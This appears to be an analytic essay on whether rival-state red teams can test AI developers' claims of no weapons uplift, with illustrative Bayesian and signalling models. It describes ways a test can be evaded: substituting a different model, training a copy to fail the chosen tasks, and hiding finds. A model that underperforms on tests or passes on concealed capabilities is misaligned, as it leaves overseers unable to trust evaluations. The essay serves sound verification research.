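# Rival-state red teams as a test of claims that an AI model gives no weapons uplift

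## What a no-uplift claim says and why a rival doubts it

Rival-state red-teaming is a proposed way for one country to check another's claims about the dangers of its artificial intelligence. A red team plays the attacker to find weaknesses. AI developers already use such teams, hiring specialists to push a model towards harmful answers before release. Under the proposal, a team from a competing state would try to disprove a claim by a developer or its government that a model gives no meaningful help towards chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons. No public record shows two rival states agreeing to such a test, so the case for it rests on argument, precedents from arms control, and what developers have learned from testing their own models.

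Uplift is the added ability to make or use a weapon that a person or group gains from an AI model, compared with what they could do without it. A model that recites a textbook, for example, gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, used much the same definition in its launch post for Claude Fable 5, which referred to information or advice that malicious actors "couldn't have received from other sources". A no-uplift claim is a claim that a model gives no uplift above a stated threshold to a stated kind of user.

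### What the claim has to name

A claim that a model gives no weapons uplift has to name the weapon. "Our model does not help anyone build weapons" is too vague to test, because growing a virus, enriching uranium and breaking into a power company's network have little in common, and a model can be good at helping with one and poor at helping with another.

A no-uplift claim also has to specify the user, because a result for novices is weak evidence about more capable users, and vice versa. A novice lacks almost all the relevant knowledge and skill, including the laboratory skill that comes only from practice. An expert may lack only one specialism. A state programme can hire the specialist, and may want the model mainly to save time. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, a 2026 outline of joint work among evaluators from China, Europe and the United States, distinguishes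 cases where AI lowers barriers for people with little expertise from cases where it extends what capable people can already do.

The claim also needs a threshold below which the speaker treats uplift as too small to matter, since almost any good model saves almost any user some time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and to deploy them. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new ones. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database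 of companies' terms and policies, reports that version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy changed the CB-2 test from assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to substituting for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears to set a higher bar, so a rival would want to know which version a claim refers to.

A no-uplift claim also depends on what counts as "the model". The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers add safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) that stop users from reaching capabilities the model has. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have the same weights. Fable 5 is the public version and has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant filters lifted and is available only to a small number of vetted partners. When a Fable filter triggers in one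 of Anthropic's apps, the system passes the request to an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at release) and notifies the user. A tester who asked Fable 5 about virology through the app might therefore have measured the filters and Opus 4.8, and learned almost nothing about the new weights.

For this reason the claimant has to name a declared model, the specific version it submits for testing, and state whether the safeguards are on. Even then, the claim may be open to dispute. NTI points out that a model's score can change if one tester sets its reasoning effort to "high" and another uses "max", and published results do not always report the setting.

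### Two current results

One fairly careful claim concerns Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. In its summary of the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and concludes that it does not cross CB-2. The company evaluated the underlying model without the additional safeguards in its products. The CB-2 conclusion relies on red-teaming by experts, who found that the model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on papers' abstracts, and made errors that users without the right expertise did not notice.

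The claim therefore specifies the weapon, the user, the threshold, the version and the state of the safeguards, but it still leaves a lot open. The CB-1 half is more a precaution than a measurement. Opus 5.5 is about as capable as earlier models that Anthropic had "conservatively treated" as reaching the threshold, and Anthropic wrote about one of them, Mythos 5.1, that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes. The two definitions also leave a gap between them. CB-1 concerns people with basic training who want known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new weapons. A trained team that wants to make a known agent faster or more reliably fits neither description well, and that is arguably the most ordinary case for a state programme. A model found to be below CB-2 may also still help experts, because the threshold is whether the model can replace the rare specialist.

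The other result comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in four-hour sessions on tasks that together model reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The core tasks formed a series: keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind that researchers use to carry genes.

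Four of the 77 people with AI completed that sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). These rates favor a no-uplift claim, but with only nine successes in all, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a model that cuts a novice's chances to about a quarter and with one that more than doubles them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they estimated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

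Other results from the same trial suggest some uplift. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers also fitted a model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated about a 1.4-fold effect on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. These results are evidence against a very large effect on novices in the summer of 2025, and they are valuable because few studies have put people in a real laboratory.

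The result does not carry over to experts, to people who must also find their own materials and equipment, or to later models, and Anthropic alone has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. It also reflects what these particular users, who had four hours of training, got out of the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst-case estimate.

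### Why a low score does not settle the matter

That warning concerns elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do through prompting, tools, expert guidance or further training. Testers learn what a model can do by getting it to do it, so a failure means either that the model lacks the ability or that they elicited it poorly. According to NTI, low performance can help rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the testers elicited the system adequately.

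One good demonstration of uplift therefore refutes the claim, whoever gives it, provided that others can check it. A failed search supports the claim only in proportion to how likely the searchers were to find the capability if it existed. The rival has trouble judging that likelihood because, unlike the claimant, it has only a report of how hard the searchers tried.

NTI also distinguishes three kinds of test that are easily confused in reports. A capability evaluation measures what a model or system can do on set tasks. A safeguard evaluation measures whether the controls hold, and a good result is not evidence that the underlying model lacks the ability. An uplift study, such as the novice trial, measures how access changes what people achieve. A government could cite any of the three to support the claim "our model is safe", and another government would have to work out which kind of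 test the claim relied on.

### The rival's doubts

Call the state that makes the claim, together with its developer, the host. The rival has three reasons to discount what the host reports.

The host may not have tried hard. A developer that wants to release a model gains from a low score, and weak effort is easy and leaves few traces. Tests can also fall short without bad faith. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably stays below CB-2. But it notes that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. It also estimates that on an automated RNA design task, the human comparison group had between two and ten times the model's resources. The reviewers say they cannot be sure this held the score down.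 A hostile government will not be sure either, given that sympathetic readers with the public documents could not settle the question.

The host may have found uplift and not reported it. Any responsible report on weapons leaves out details, and an outsider cannot tell whether they were withheld for safety or for advantage. A company might stay silent to protect its reputation, but a state that discovers its model can help design a new agent also has a military reason to do so. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that self-reporting by developers does not replace external oversight and that a third party trusted by every side may be hard to find.

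The host may also have tested a different model from the one its claim covers. Developers sometimes do this openly and for good reason. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran its expert red-teaming and uplift trials on an earlier "helpful-only" version, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden the capability. The company expected the final model to be broadly similar in the relevant abilities but did not compare the two directly. A host that meant to deceive could make the same substitution secretly, or could train the dangerous knowledge out of a copy and submit that for testing. A rival who can only query the model cannot see which weights produce the answers. Examining the model's inner workings would not settle the matter either, because the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for doing so inadequate for proving anything reliably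 to another party.

The proposal is to let the rival search for uplift itself. The host names the declared model and states the claim in full, including the weapon, user, threshold and safeguards. The rival sends or chooses a red team, which gets agreed access for an agreed time, does its own elicitation and has every reason to succeed. If the team demonstrates uplift above the threshold, it has refuted the claim. If it cannot, the rival no longer depends on the host's effort or candour, because its own people did the work and saw the results. However skilled the team is, the host could still have given it a different model, and only separate proof of which model is running would address that doubt.

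### Which claims are worth testing

A few years ago, a developer might have made the simplest claim, that its model gives no help at all. Some developers no longer say this about their strongest models. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and can likely speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and raise their chances of success. The company still placed the model below CB-2, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

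Part of the evidence came from an exercise on crop disease, in which pairs of one biologist and one specialist in using AI had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered plant pathogen. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist did better than all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The exercise had only six pairs and tested defensive planning on paper, but the result is some evidence against the claim that such a model adds nothing.

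A host has no reason to invite a rival to test a claim it has already given up, but two kinds of narrower claim remain. The first concerns a threshold. One example is the finding that Opus 5.5 cannot replace the scarce specialist. Another is the statement in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, that uplift is "limited" for people who otherwise lack the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons. A rival would want a number or a task instead of "limited". The second kind concerns a safeguarded version of a model, such as the claim that the filters on Fable 5 keep the public from using Mythos 5's biology capabilities.

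Which of these a rival should care about depends on whom it fears. If it fears a terrorist group with an ordinary account, a test of the safeguarded version addresses that fear, so long as nobody steals the weights. Anthropic thinks a determined and highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded abilities, for instance by stealing them. If the rival fears the host's own weapons laboratories, a clean result on the public version should not reassure it, because those laboratories could presumably get the model without the filters. The rival would then need the threshold claim tested with expert users and no safeguards, and the host would probably be least willing to show that version.

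## What it is worth when a rival searches and reports nothing

Suppose a rival red team tests the declared model for the agreed number of weeks, and the rival government then makes no accusation. How much this supports the host's no-uplift claim depends on who is judging it, because the rival government can read its team's report, while third states (all governments other than the host and the rival) hear only what the rival chooses to say.

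The rival can draw a fairly simple inference from its own team's failed search. Suppose it began by thinking there was an even chance that the model gave uplift above the threshold, and that its team had an 80% chance of finding any such uplift. The team is certain to find nothing if there is no such uplift, and has a 20% chance of finding nothing if there is. After a failed search, the rival should therefore put the chance of uplift at about 17%. That estimate may still be too low if the rival overrates its team or the team slants its report to please superiors.

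The testers who best inform a rival may not be the ones who best convince third states, which have to judge the testers' honesty as well as their skill. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, modelled a policy maker who favours a project but needs parliament's approval. If she only wants to learn whether the project is worthwhile, her best adviser favours it exactly as much as she does. If parliament is much more sceptical, she does better with an adviser whose view is closer to parliament's, because parliament has to believe the advice too. By the same logic, a rival that only wants to inform itself should send its own people, but one that also wants to convince Brazil or Indonesia might do better to put Brazilians or Indonesians on the team.

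### The calculation for a third state

Let U be the claim that the model gives uplift above the threshold. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the testers find uplift if U is true. Let r be the chance that they report uplift if they find it, and a the chance that they allege uplift if they find none. The calculation uses the same a whether or not U is true, since testers who have found nothing are in the same position either way.

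If U is true, silence can come about in two ways. The testers may find the uplift and keep quiet, or they may miss it and not invent any. If U is false there is nothing to find, and silence requires only that they invent nothing. So:

P(silence | U) = d(1 − r) + (1 − d)(1 − a)

P(silence | not U) = 1 − a

Silence is evidence against uplift only if it is less likely when U is true than when it is false, which means d(1 − r) + (1 − d)(1 − a) < 1 − a. Subtracting (1 − d)(1 − a) from both sides leaves d(1 − r) < d(1 − a), and dividing by d gives r > a, so the testers must be more likely to report a real find than to invent one after finding nothing.

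Silence multiplies the odds of U by the first probability divided by the second, which simplifies to 1 − d(r − a)/(1 − a). Better testers (a higher d) make the effect larger but cannot change its direction. If r equals a, silence gives a third state no evidence about U, however good the red team is.

The table assumes that a third state initially puts the chance of uplift at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. All the table's values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a rival red team.

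| Tester | d | r | a | Belief in uplift after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, reports half its finds | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 16.7% |
| Hostile, reports every find | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 4.8% |
| Hostile, reports every find, often accuses falsely | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| Hostile, hides half its finds | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.0% |
| Hostile, hides half its finds, often accuses falsely | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20.0% |
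| Hostile, hides most finds, often accuses falsely | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 27.0% |

If the friendly tester reports nothing, we multiply the odds that the model gives weapons uplift by 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.2, and the probability falls only from 20% to 16.7%. If the tester is hostile and would report anything it found, the factor is 0.2 and the probability falls below 5%.

A habit of false accusation leaves the 4.8% unchanged when r is 1. Silence then means that the testers found nothing, and testers who find nothing are equally likely to stay silent whether they missed a capability or there was none to find. False accusations do make silence rarer and accusations much less informative. With a at 0.5, the third state will hear silence after 42% of tests instead of 84%, and a host whose model gives no uplift has an even chance of being accused. If the testers never invented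 anything, an accusation would settle the matter, but with d = 0.8, r = 1 and a = 0.5, it raises the third state's belief that the model gives uplift only from 20% to 31%.

A rival's silence is weaker evidence against uplift if the rival may be hiding what it finds. If it hides half its finds, its silence leaves the belief in uplift at 13%. If it also makes false accusations half the time, its silence carries no information. In the last row, silence raises the belief in uplift. That rival often accuses without cause and tends to hide real finds, so its silence gives the third state reason to suspect that it found something.

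The low r in the friendly row may look unfair to friendly testers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares evaluators who depend on AI companies with the credit-rating agencies that, before 2008, were paid by the issuers they rated. The comparison is a reason to expect a low r, but it doesn't give a figure, and the paper's two simulations of such capture gave opposite results on whether it makes the market more or less concentrated. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that government institutes in Britain and the United States found problems in pre-deployment tests that developers then fixed. Those testers told the developers, but for a third state, r counts only the finds that reach third states. Even if a friendly tester with d at 0.4 reported every find, the belief would be 13%, the same as for a hostile tester with twice the detection probability that hides half of what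 it finds.

### What theories of biased experts add

The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision-maker can have good reason to consult a biased adviser. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, explains that Calvert's advisers have no aims of their own and recommend each option with a fixed probability, which may favour one option over another. Under that assumption, advice that goes against the known bias is highly informative. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert leaders to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. A rival's silence is informative in the same way if the rival is biased towards accusation. Like Calvert's model, the calculation above simplifies by treating r and a as fixed, although a government can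 choose them afresh for each test.

Calvert also found that, under some reasonable conditions, a rational decision-maker should prefer sources that share her existing leaning. In the illustrative numbers, a wary state that bans the model if it puts the chance of uplift above 10% would do so at its starting estimate of 20%. Silence from a candid hostile team would lower that estimate to 4.8% and change the state's decision, but silence from the friendly team would lower it only to 16.7%. A relaxed state that bans the model only above 50% would allow it whatever the rival reported, because even an accusation from a frequent accuser would raise its estimate only to 31%. An admission of uplift by the host's friends would change its decision. Rival testing is therefore most useful to governments that already distrust the host.

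Partisans may also work harder. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, considered investigators whose reward depends on the decision that follows. One person who looks for evidence on both sides may find some for each that cancels out, so the decision and the reward are the same as if that person had found nothing. Two advocates, each rewarded for winning, do not have this problem. A red team that succeeds only by demonstrating uplift is like an advocate, except that its own government sets the reward and may reward something other than winning the argument.

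Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, found that an adviser who disagrees more with a decision-maker searches harder for evidence but discloses less of what he finds. In their model, the two want the same outcome but start with different opinions about the facts. The adviser chooses how hard to search, and he can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Disagreement makes him search harder partly because he expects the evidence to persuade the decision-maker, and partly because he knows she will count it against his opinion if he presents none.

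This can be compatible with the table's second row, which pairs a high d with perfect reporting, because the adviser in Che and Kartik's model hides evidence against his own opinion. A rival convinced that the AI model is dangerous would hide signs that it was harmless and publish every sign of danger. If the rival wanted only to win the argument, r would be close to 1.

But more bias is not always better. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful, and later replace the informed one. A third state might similarly prefer a moderately hostile tester to the host's worst enemy.

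Kydd's work on mediation helps explain why a neutral international tester may not be the obvious answer. In his model, a party to a dispute must decide how much to concede without knowing whether its opponent would fight, and a mediator has some information about this. If she says the opponent will back down, the party concedes less and the risk of war rises. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore say that the opponent will fight, whatever she believes, and the party will ignore her. A mediator who shares some of the party's stake would tell it when no concession was needed, so it can believe her when she says that one is. But if she sympathizes too much, she would rather risk war than see a concession that the party itself would want to make.

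Kydd illustrates this with two crises. In the Falklands crisis of 1982, the United States truthfully warned Argentina's generals that Britain would fight, but they didn't believe it. In Kosovo in 1999, Serbia's leader gave way after an envoy from Russia, which was sympathetic to Serbia, warned him of a NATO ground invasion. Kydd notes a competing explanation for the second case, in which Russia was no longer on Serbia's side and the invasion threat mattered little.

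Like the peace-loving mediator, a tester who mainly wants an AI agreement to survive has a reason to report a clean result whatever the search turned up. A third state that fears the host's weapons laboratories has more reason to believe a rival, which shares that fear. Hostility helps only up to a point, because a rival much more hostile than the third state may accuse the host when the third state, knowing the same facts, would not.

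Kydd's mediators are only partly comparable to rival testers. His mediators send messages that nobody can check, while testers can in principle show others what they found. He also assumes that the mediator wants an agreement, and he excludes mediators who gain from prolonging a conflict, as a rival might. *Biased Mediation* presents another model, in which biased and neutral mediators can be equally effective once the parties have accepted them, and the parties accept a biased one only if the bias is not too strong. Kydd's argument therefore supports using a tester who shares the listener's fears, but it does not show that neutral testers are useless.

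### A rival that wants the capability for itself

The assumption in these theories most likely to fail is that an expert gains from a discovery only by changing somebody's decision. A red team that gets weapons help out of a model has found something its own government can use. The government might use the method through ordinary accounts, or apply what it has learned to get the same help from its own models. Publishing the finding would prompt the host to add safeguards and would tell everyone else what to look for. The temptation to keep quiet is probably strongest in cyber, where an attack is often most useful while the victim does not know about it.

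Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker can get all the relevant facts from people with a stake in the outcome, assuming the information can be verified. A sceptical decision-maker who understands the subject and knows what the informant wants may need only one informant, because she can assume the worst about anything he holds back. For example, if a seller refuses to show the survey of a house, the survey is presumably bad. A less sophisticated decision-maker may still learn the truth from competing informants if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

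Assuming the worst works less well with a red team that reports nothing than with a seller who withholds a survey. A seller with a good survey can show it, so refusing looks bad. A red team that honestly found nothing can show that it searched, but it has no document to prove that its failure was real rather than feigned. A third state that assumed the worst every time a team reported nothing would therefore condemn every model.

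Competition between the host and the rival may also fail to expose uplift, because a rival that finds a capability worth keeping wants silence, even though it would otherwise want a scandal. The host wants a clean result, so both states then have an interest in leaving third states uninformed. The rival might even offer its silence in exchange for a concession on something else.

Concealment is therefore likely to be worst for the most dangerous finds, which a single value of r doesn't capture. Suppose the third state's 20% estimate of the chance of uplift consists of a 15% chance of modest uplift and a 5% chance of serious uplift. The rival has a 0.8 chance of finding either. It reports every modest find, keeps every serious one secret and makes no false reports. If the rival reports nothing, the third state should lower its estimate of the chance of any uplift from 20% to 9.1%, but raise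 its estimate for serious uplift slightly, from 5% to 5.7%. These values are again illustrative, and extreme, but they show how a test could reassure third states about modest uplift while giving them almost no information about serious uplift.

Third states may not know which kind of rival they are dealing with. If the rival is equally likely to be an accuser (r = 1, a = 0.5) or a hoarder, who reports nothing and invents nothing, and d is 0.8, silence lowers belief in uplift from 20% to 15.5%. Silence from a known accuser would lower it to 4.8%. Silence also raises the chance that the rival is a hoarder from 50% to about 70%, because a hoarder is always silent. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) reaches a related result for verifiable information, which is that some experts can get exactly the outcome they want when the decision-maker is unsure which way an expert is biased.

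A government may also keep quiet about uplift it would like to expose. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal intelligence about others' nuclear violations but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods. A red team's methods are sensitive too, because a convincing account of how it got weapons help from a model would show how good its country is at elicitation, and perhaps what that country's weapons scientists know.

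The host's own silence should be read in a similar way. *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) models an interested party that may or may not have found evidence and can pretend to have found none. Suppose the evidence is right 80% of the time, the listener initially gives the party's case a 50% chance of being true, and the party always hides bad news. If the listener thinks there was a 90% chance that the party had evidence, silence lowers her belief in its case to about 25%. If she thinks there was only a 50% chance, silence lowers her belief to 40%. A developer thus loses less by hiding a bad result when others believe that it barely looked, which is one reason to prefer a tester with a motive to look hard.

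### Rules for reporting and settling claims

Rules agreed before the test could make a rival more likely to report what it finds (a higher r) and less likely to invent findings (a lower a). No such test is on record, so we can only reason about their effects.

The host and the rival would first need to agree in writing on what counts as success, so that neither could change the criteria after seeing the result. Beyond what the claim itself specifies, the criteria might name the tasks, the comparison group without the model, the permitted tools and the score that refutes the claim. The number of attempts matters as much as the score. If each task had a 5% chance of producing an apparent success by luck, a team that tried 20 independent tasks would have a 64% chance of at least one. Hosts can exploit repetition too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants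 of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing Llama 4. It also cites simulations in which testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points.

Fixed criteria would mainly lower a. They would not force a rival to report what it finds, and an unforeseen danger may fall outside the agreed definition. The host could also use the criteria to prepare. If it knew the exact tasks, it could train the model to fail at those and leave related abilities intact, so the agreement might fix the type of task and the scoring but let the rival choose the particular tasks later.

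When the rival believes it has succeeded, the rules could require it to repeat the result before a joint panel of specialists from the host, the rival and some third states, which would make false accusations much harder. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* studies legal systems that rely on evidence that is easier or harder to produce depending on what really happened. It concludes that evidence nobody can fake is unlikely to be the best choice even where it exists. The paper is about fines and deterrence, but one lesson carries over to the rival's demonstration, which need not be impossible to fake as long as faking it is far harder than giving a real one.

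If the panel cut a from 0.5 to 0.05, with d at 0.8 and r still at 1, an upheld accusation could raise a third state's belief from 20% to about 80%, instead of 31%. But the rival might then report fewer real finds, because it would have to reveal its methods. If r fell to 0.7, an upheld accusation would still raise the belief to 74%, but silence would be less reassuring than without the panel, lowering the belief to about 10% rather than 4.8%.

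Confidentiality could limit that loss. According to a summary of Carnegie and Carson's article, member states shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, when the agency became better able to protect it. Acton's *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014) treats such sharing as risky for both the agencies that give intelligence and the organisations that receive it, but critical to verifying arms-control agreements. An AI panel would have to protect the rival's methods, the host's secrets and the weapons information, and third states would have to accept its verdict without seeing the evidence. Testers might also need legal protection, especially foreign officials trying to extract weapons help from a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses safe harbours for independent evaluators.

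Even an honest panel will find some cases hard to decide. Watching a model produce a correct protocol proves that it can do so, but doesn't prove uplift, and measuring uplift in biology may take a laboratory trial larger than the one by Hong and colleagues. The members may also split along national lines, or neutral members may prefer a verdict that preserves the agreement, as Kydd's argument suggests. Letting the rival decide alone would still be a mistake. Che and Kartik found that giving an adviser the decision weakens his motive to gather evidence, since he has no one left to persuade.

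A panel hears only the finds that the rival brings to it, so detecting concealment requires another tool. The test system could record every query and answer in an encrypted log. The host, the rival and a third party would each hold a digital fingerprint of the log, so that anyone could detect a later change. The panel would need the right to open logs at random or whenever a third state asked, because a host and a rival that both want silence would never trigger a rule that opens logs only when they disagree. If the prospect of such checks raised r from 0.5 to 0.8 (with d at 0.8 and a at 0), silence would lower a third state's belief to 8.3% instead of 13%. Logs would also let others check how hard the team tried.

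Even a log may not show how much the model helped. The model's decisive contribution may be a hint that an auditor without weapons expertise would miss. The team can also ask for harmless-looking pieces and put them together at home, where nobody is recording. Anyone who reads the log also learns the rival's methods, and a host that obtained it could use them to get dangerous help from its own model. A published summary might be safer, but *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that organisations under evaluation have strong incentives to influence reporting in misleading ways, and that reports need to include key context. The panel would have to write or at least approve the summary.

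Penalties could back up the other rules. A rival that made an accusation and failed to support it might forfeit a deposit or lose its next turn to test. This would discourage invented accusations, but also true ones that are hard to prove, such as when the model worked once and then failed in front of the panel. Suppose a penalty cut a from 0.5 to 0.1 but also cut r from 0.9 to 0.6. With d at 0.8, an accusation would then raise belief to 56% instead of 29%, while silence would lower it to 12% instead of 8%. A lighter penalty for claims that were wrong but made in good faith, with the log as evidence of good faith, might deter fewer true accusations. Penalties are hard to enforce against a great power, so the realistic sanction may be that others stop believing it.

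Xu and Suen found that penalising concealment more heavily makes an interested party search less. It may even lead the party to hide evidence more often, because listeners who think it poorly informed are less suspicious of its silence. The reduced searching is less worrying for a rival red team, because a rival also wants to know for its own security whether the host's model is dangerous, whereas Xu and Suen's party searches only to influence someone else. But the rival might send a weaker team to the official test and keep its best methods for private use.

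Third states could also ask a second rival to test the same model. If each rival had an independent 0.8 chance of finding any uplift, hid half its finds and invented nothing, silence from both would lower belief in uplift to 8.3%, against 13% for silence from one. Xu and Suen found that a party is less inclined to hide evidence when another may have independent information, whichever way the other is biased. But it also has less reason to search. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* likewise concludes that a decision-maker may prefer a single biased expert to several, even if the others are biased in the opposite direction. If the two rivals searched less and each had only a 0.5 chance of finding uplift, silence from both would lower belief only to 12.3%, slightly below the 13% for one rival with a 0.8 chance.

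Adding rivals may also change how openly each one reports. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found that, under some conditions, one party's openness encourages another's when concealment harms the party that conceals, and discourages it when disclosure harms the party that discloses. Rival testing involves both harms, so the direction is hard to predict. Two teams trained in similar methods may also miss the same capability, in which case the second team's silence would add little to the first's.

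## What a state signals by agreeing to be tested

A host can turn a rival's testers away, so other governments may draw conclusions from its answer before any test begins. A developer that is hiding something seems to have much more to fear from a hostile team than one that is sure its model gives no weapons uplift. Economists have studied when people can draw inferences like this from actions that require a sacrifice and from refusals to show evidence.

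### Consent as a costly signal

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. In one example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1, in money and effort, and the second group 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so they don't get the education. The more productive workers do, because it costs them only 0.75. The employer can then use education to tell the two groups apart, even if it teaches nothing useful. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. A signal therefore works only if it costs more for the people it is meant to screen out.

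Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) applied the idea to states and distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by paying up front, for instance by mobilizing troops, or they can tie their hands by creating a political penalty at home that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through.

Agreeing to hostile testing combines elements of sunk costs and tied hands, the two kinds of signal Fearon describes. Admitting testers exposes secrets whatever they find, which is a sunk cost. The state also faces a later penalty, but only if its no-uplift claim turns out to be false, which is more like tied hands. However, Fearon's leader decides whether to break his word, while a host whose model gives uplift cannot decide whether the testers will find it.

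Agreeing to be tested is probably most like offering a product warranty. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) gives the example of a car. Buyers can't easily judge how well it is built, but anyone can see when it breaks down. If bad cars break down more often, covering breakdowns costs their makers more, so a warranty can stand in for a promise about quality. A host that consents to testing offers something similar, since it accepts public embarrassment if the rival disproves its claim.

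The penalty may have to be large to make a signal more credible. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, asked 1,707 American adults how likely an unnamed country was to carry out a threat of war over territory. They found a threat with a small sunk or tied-hands cost (2 on a scale of 0 to 10) no more credible than one with no cost, and only a cost of 10 increased credibility. The respondents were members of the public judging an abstract threat, so the result is only loosely relevant to officials judging an AI test.

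### Refusal as bad news

Grossman also studied sellers who can prove what they say. Suppose a box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. He can keep quiet but cannot lie. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about salesmen. For the same reason, a house survey that the seller hides is presumably a bad one. By this reasoning, observers should assume the worst about what a test would find if the host refuses it.

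The argument assumes that the seller loses nothing by labelling the box, that he knows what is in it, and that buyers know he knows. A hostile test does not meet these conditions; for one thing, a host that admits testers gives up secrets. If the seller's own tests might have been inconclusive, as in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, his silence is weaker evidence against him, much as in Xu and Suen's model. A host's refusal is likewise ambiguous if outsiders doubt that the host understands its own model.

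### A small model

We can put the two drawbacks of consenting into a simple calculation. Let B be what the host gains from being believed after a test that ends without an accusation. Let k be what it loses in secrecy by admitting testers, L what it loses if they expose uplift, and d the detection probability, as before. A host that refuses gains and loses nothing. We assume for now that the testers report everything they find and invent nothing.

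A clean host, whose model gives no uplift above the threshold, accepts if B > k. A host with uplift has a chance of 1 − d of gaining B and a chance of d of losing L, so it refuses if

(1 − d)B − dL < k

Consent distinguishes the two hosts only if both conditions hold. The table again uses illustrative values, B = 10 and L = 5.

| d | k | Clean host's net gain | Net gain of host with uplift | Who accepts |
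|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | −1.5 | Only the clean host |
| 0.1 | 4 | 6 | 4.5 | Both |
| 0.5 | 12 | −2 | −9.5 | Neither |

Both hosts bear the same secrecy cost k, so k alone cannot distinguish them, however large it is. The risk of exposure does, because it makes their expected gains differ by d(B + L), which is 7.5 in the first row and only 1.5 in the second. The secrecy cost matters because it can deter the other host without deterring the clean one. To do so, k must be between 2.5 and 10 when d is 0.5, and between 8.5 and 10 when d is 0.1.

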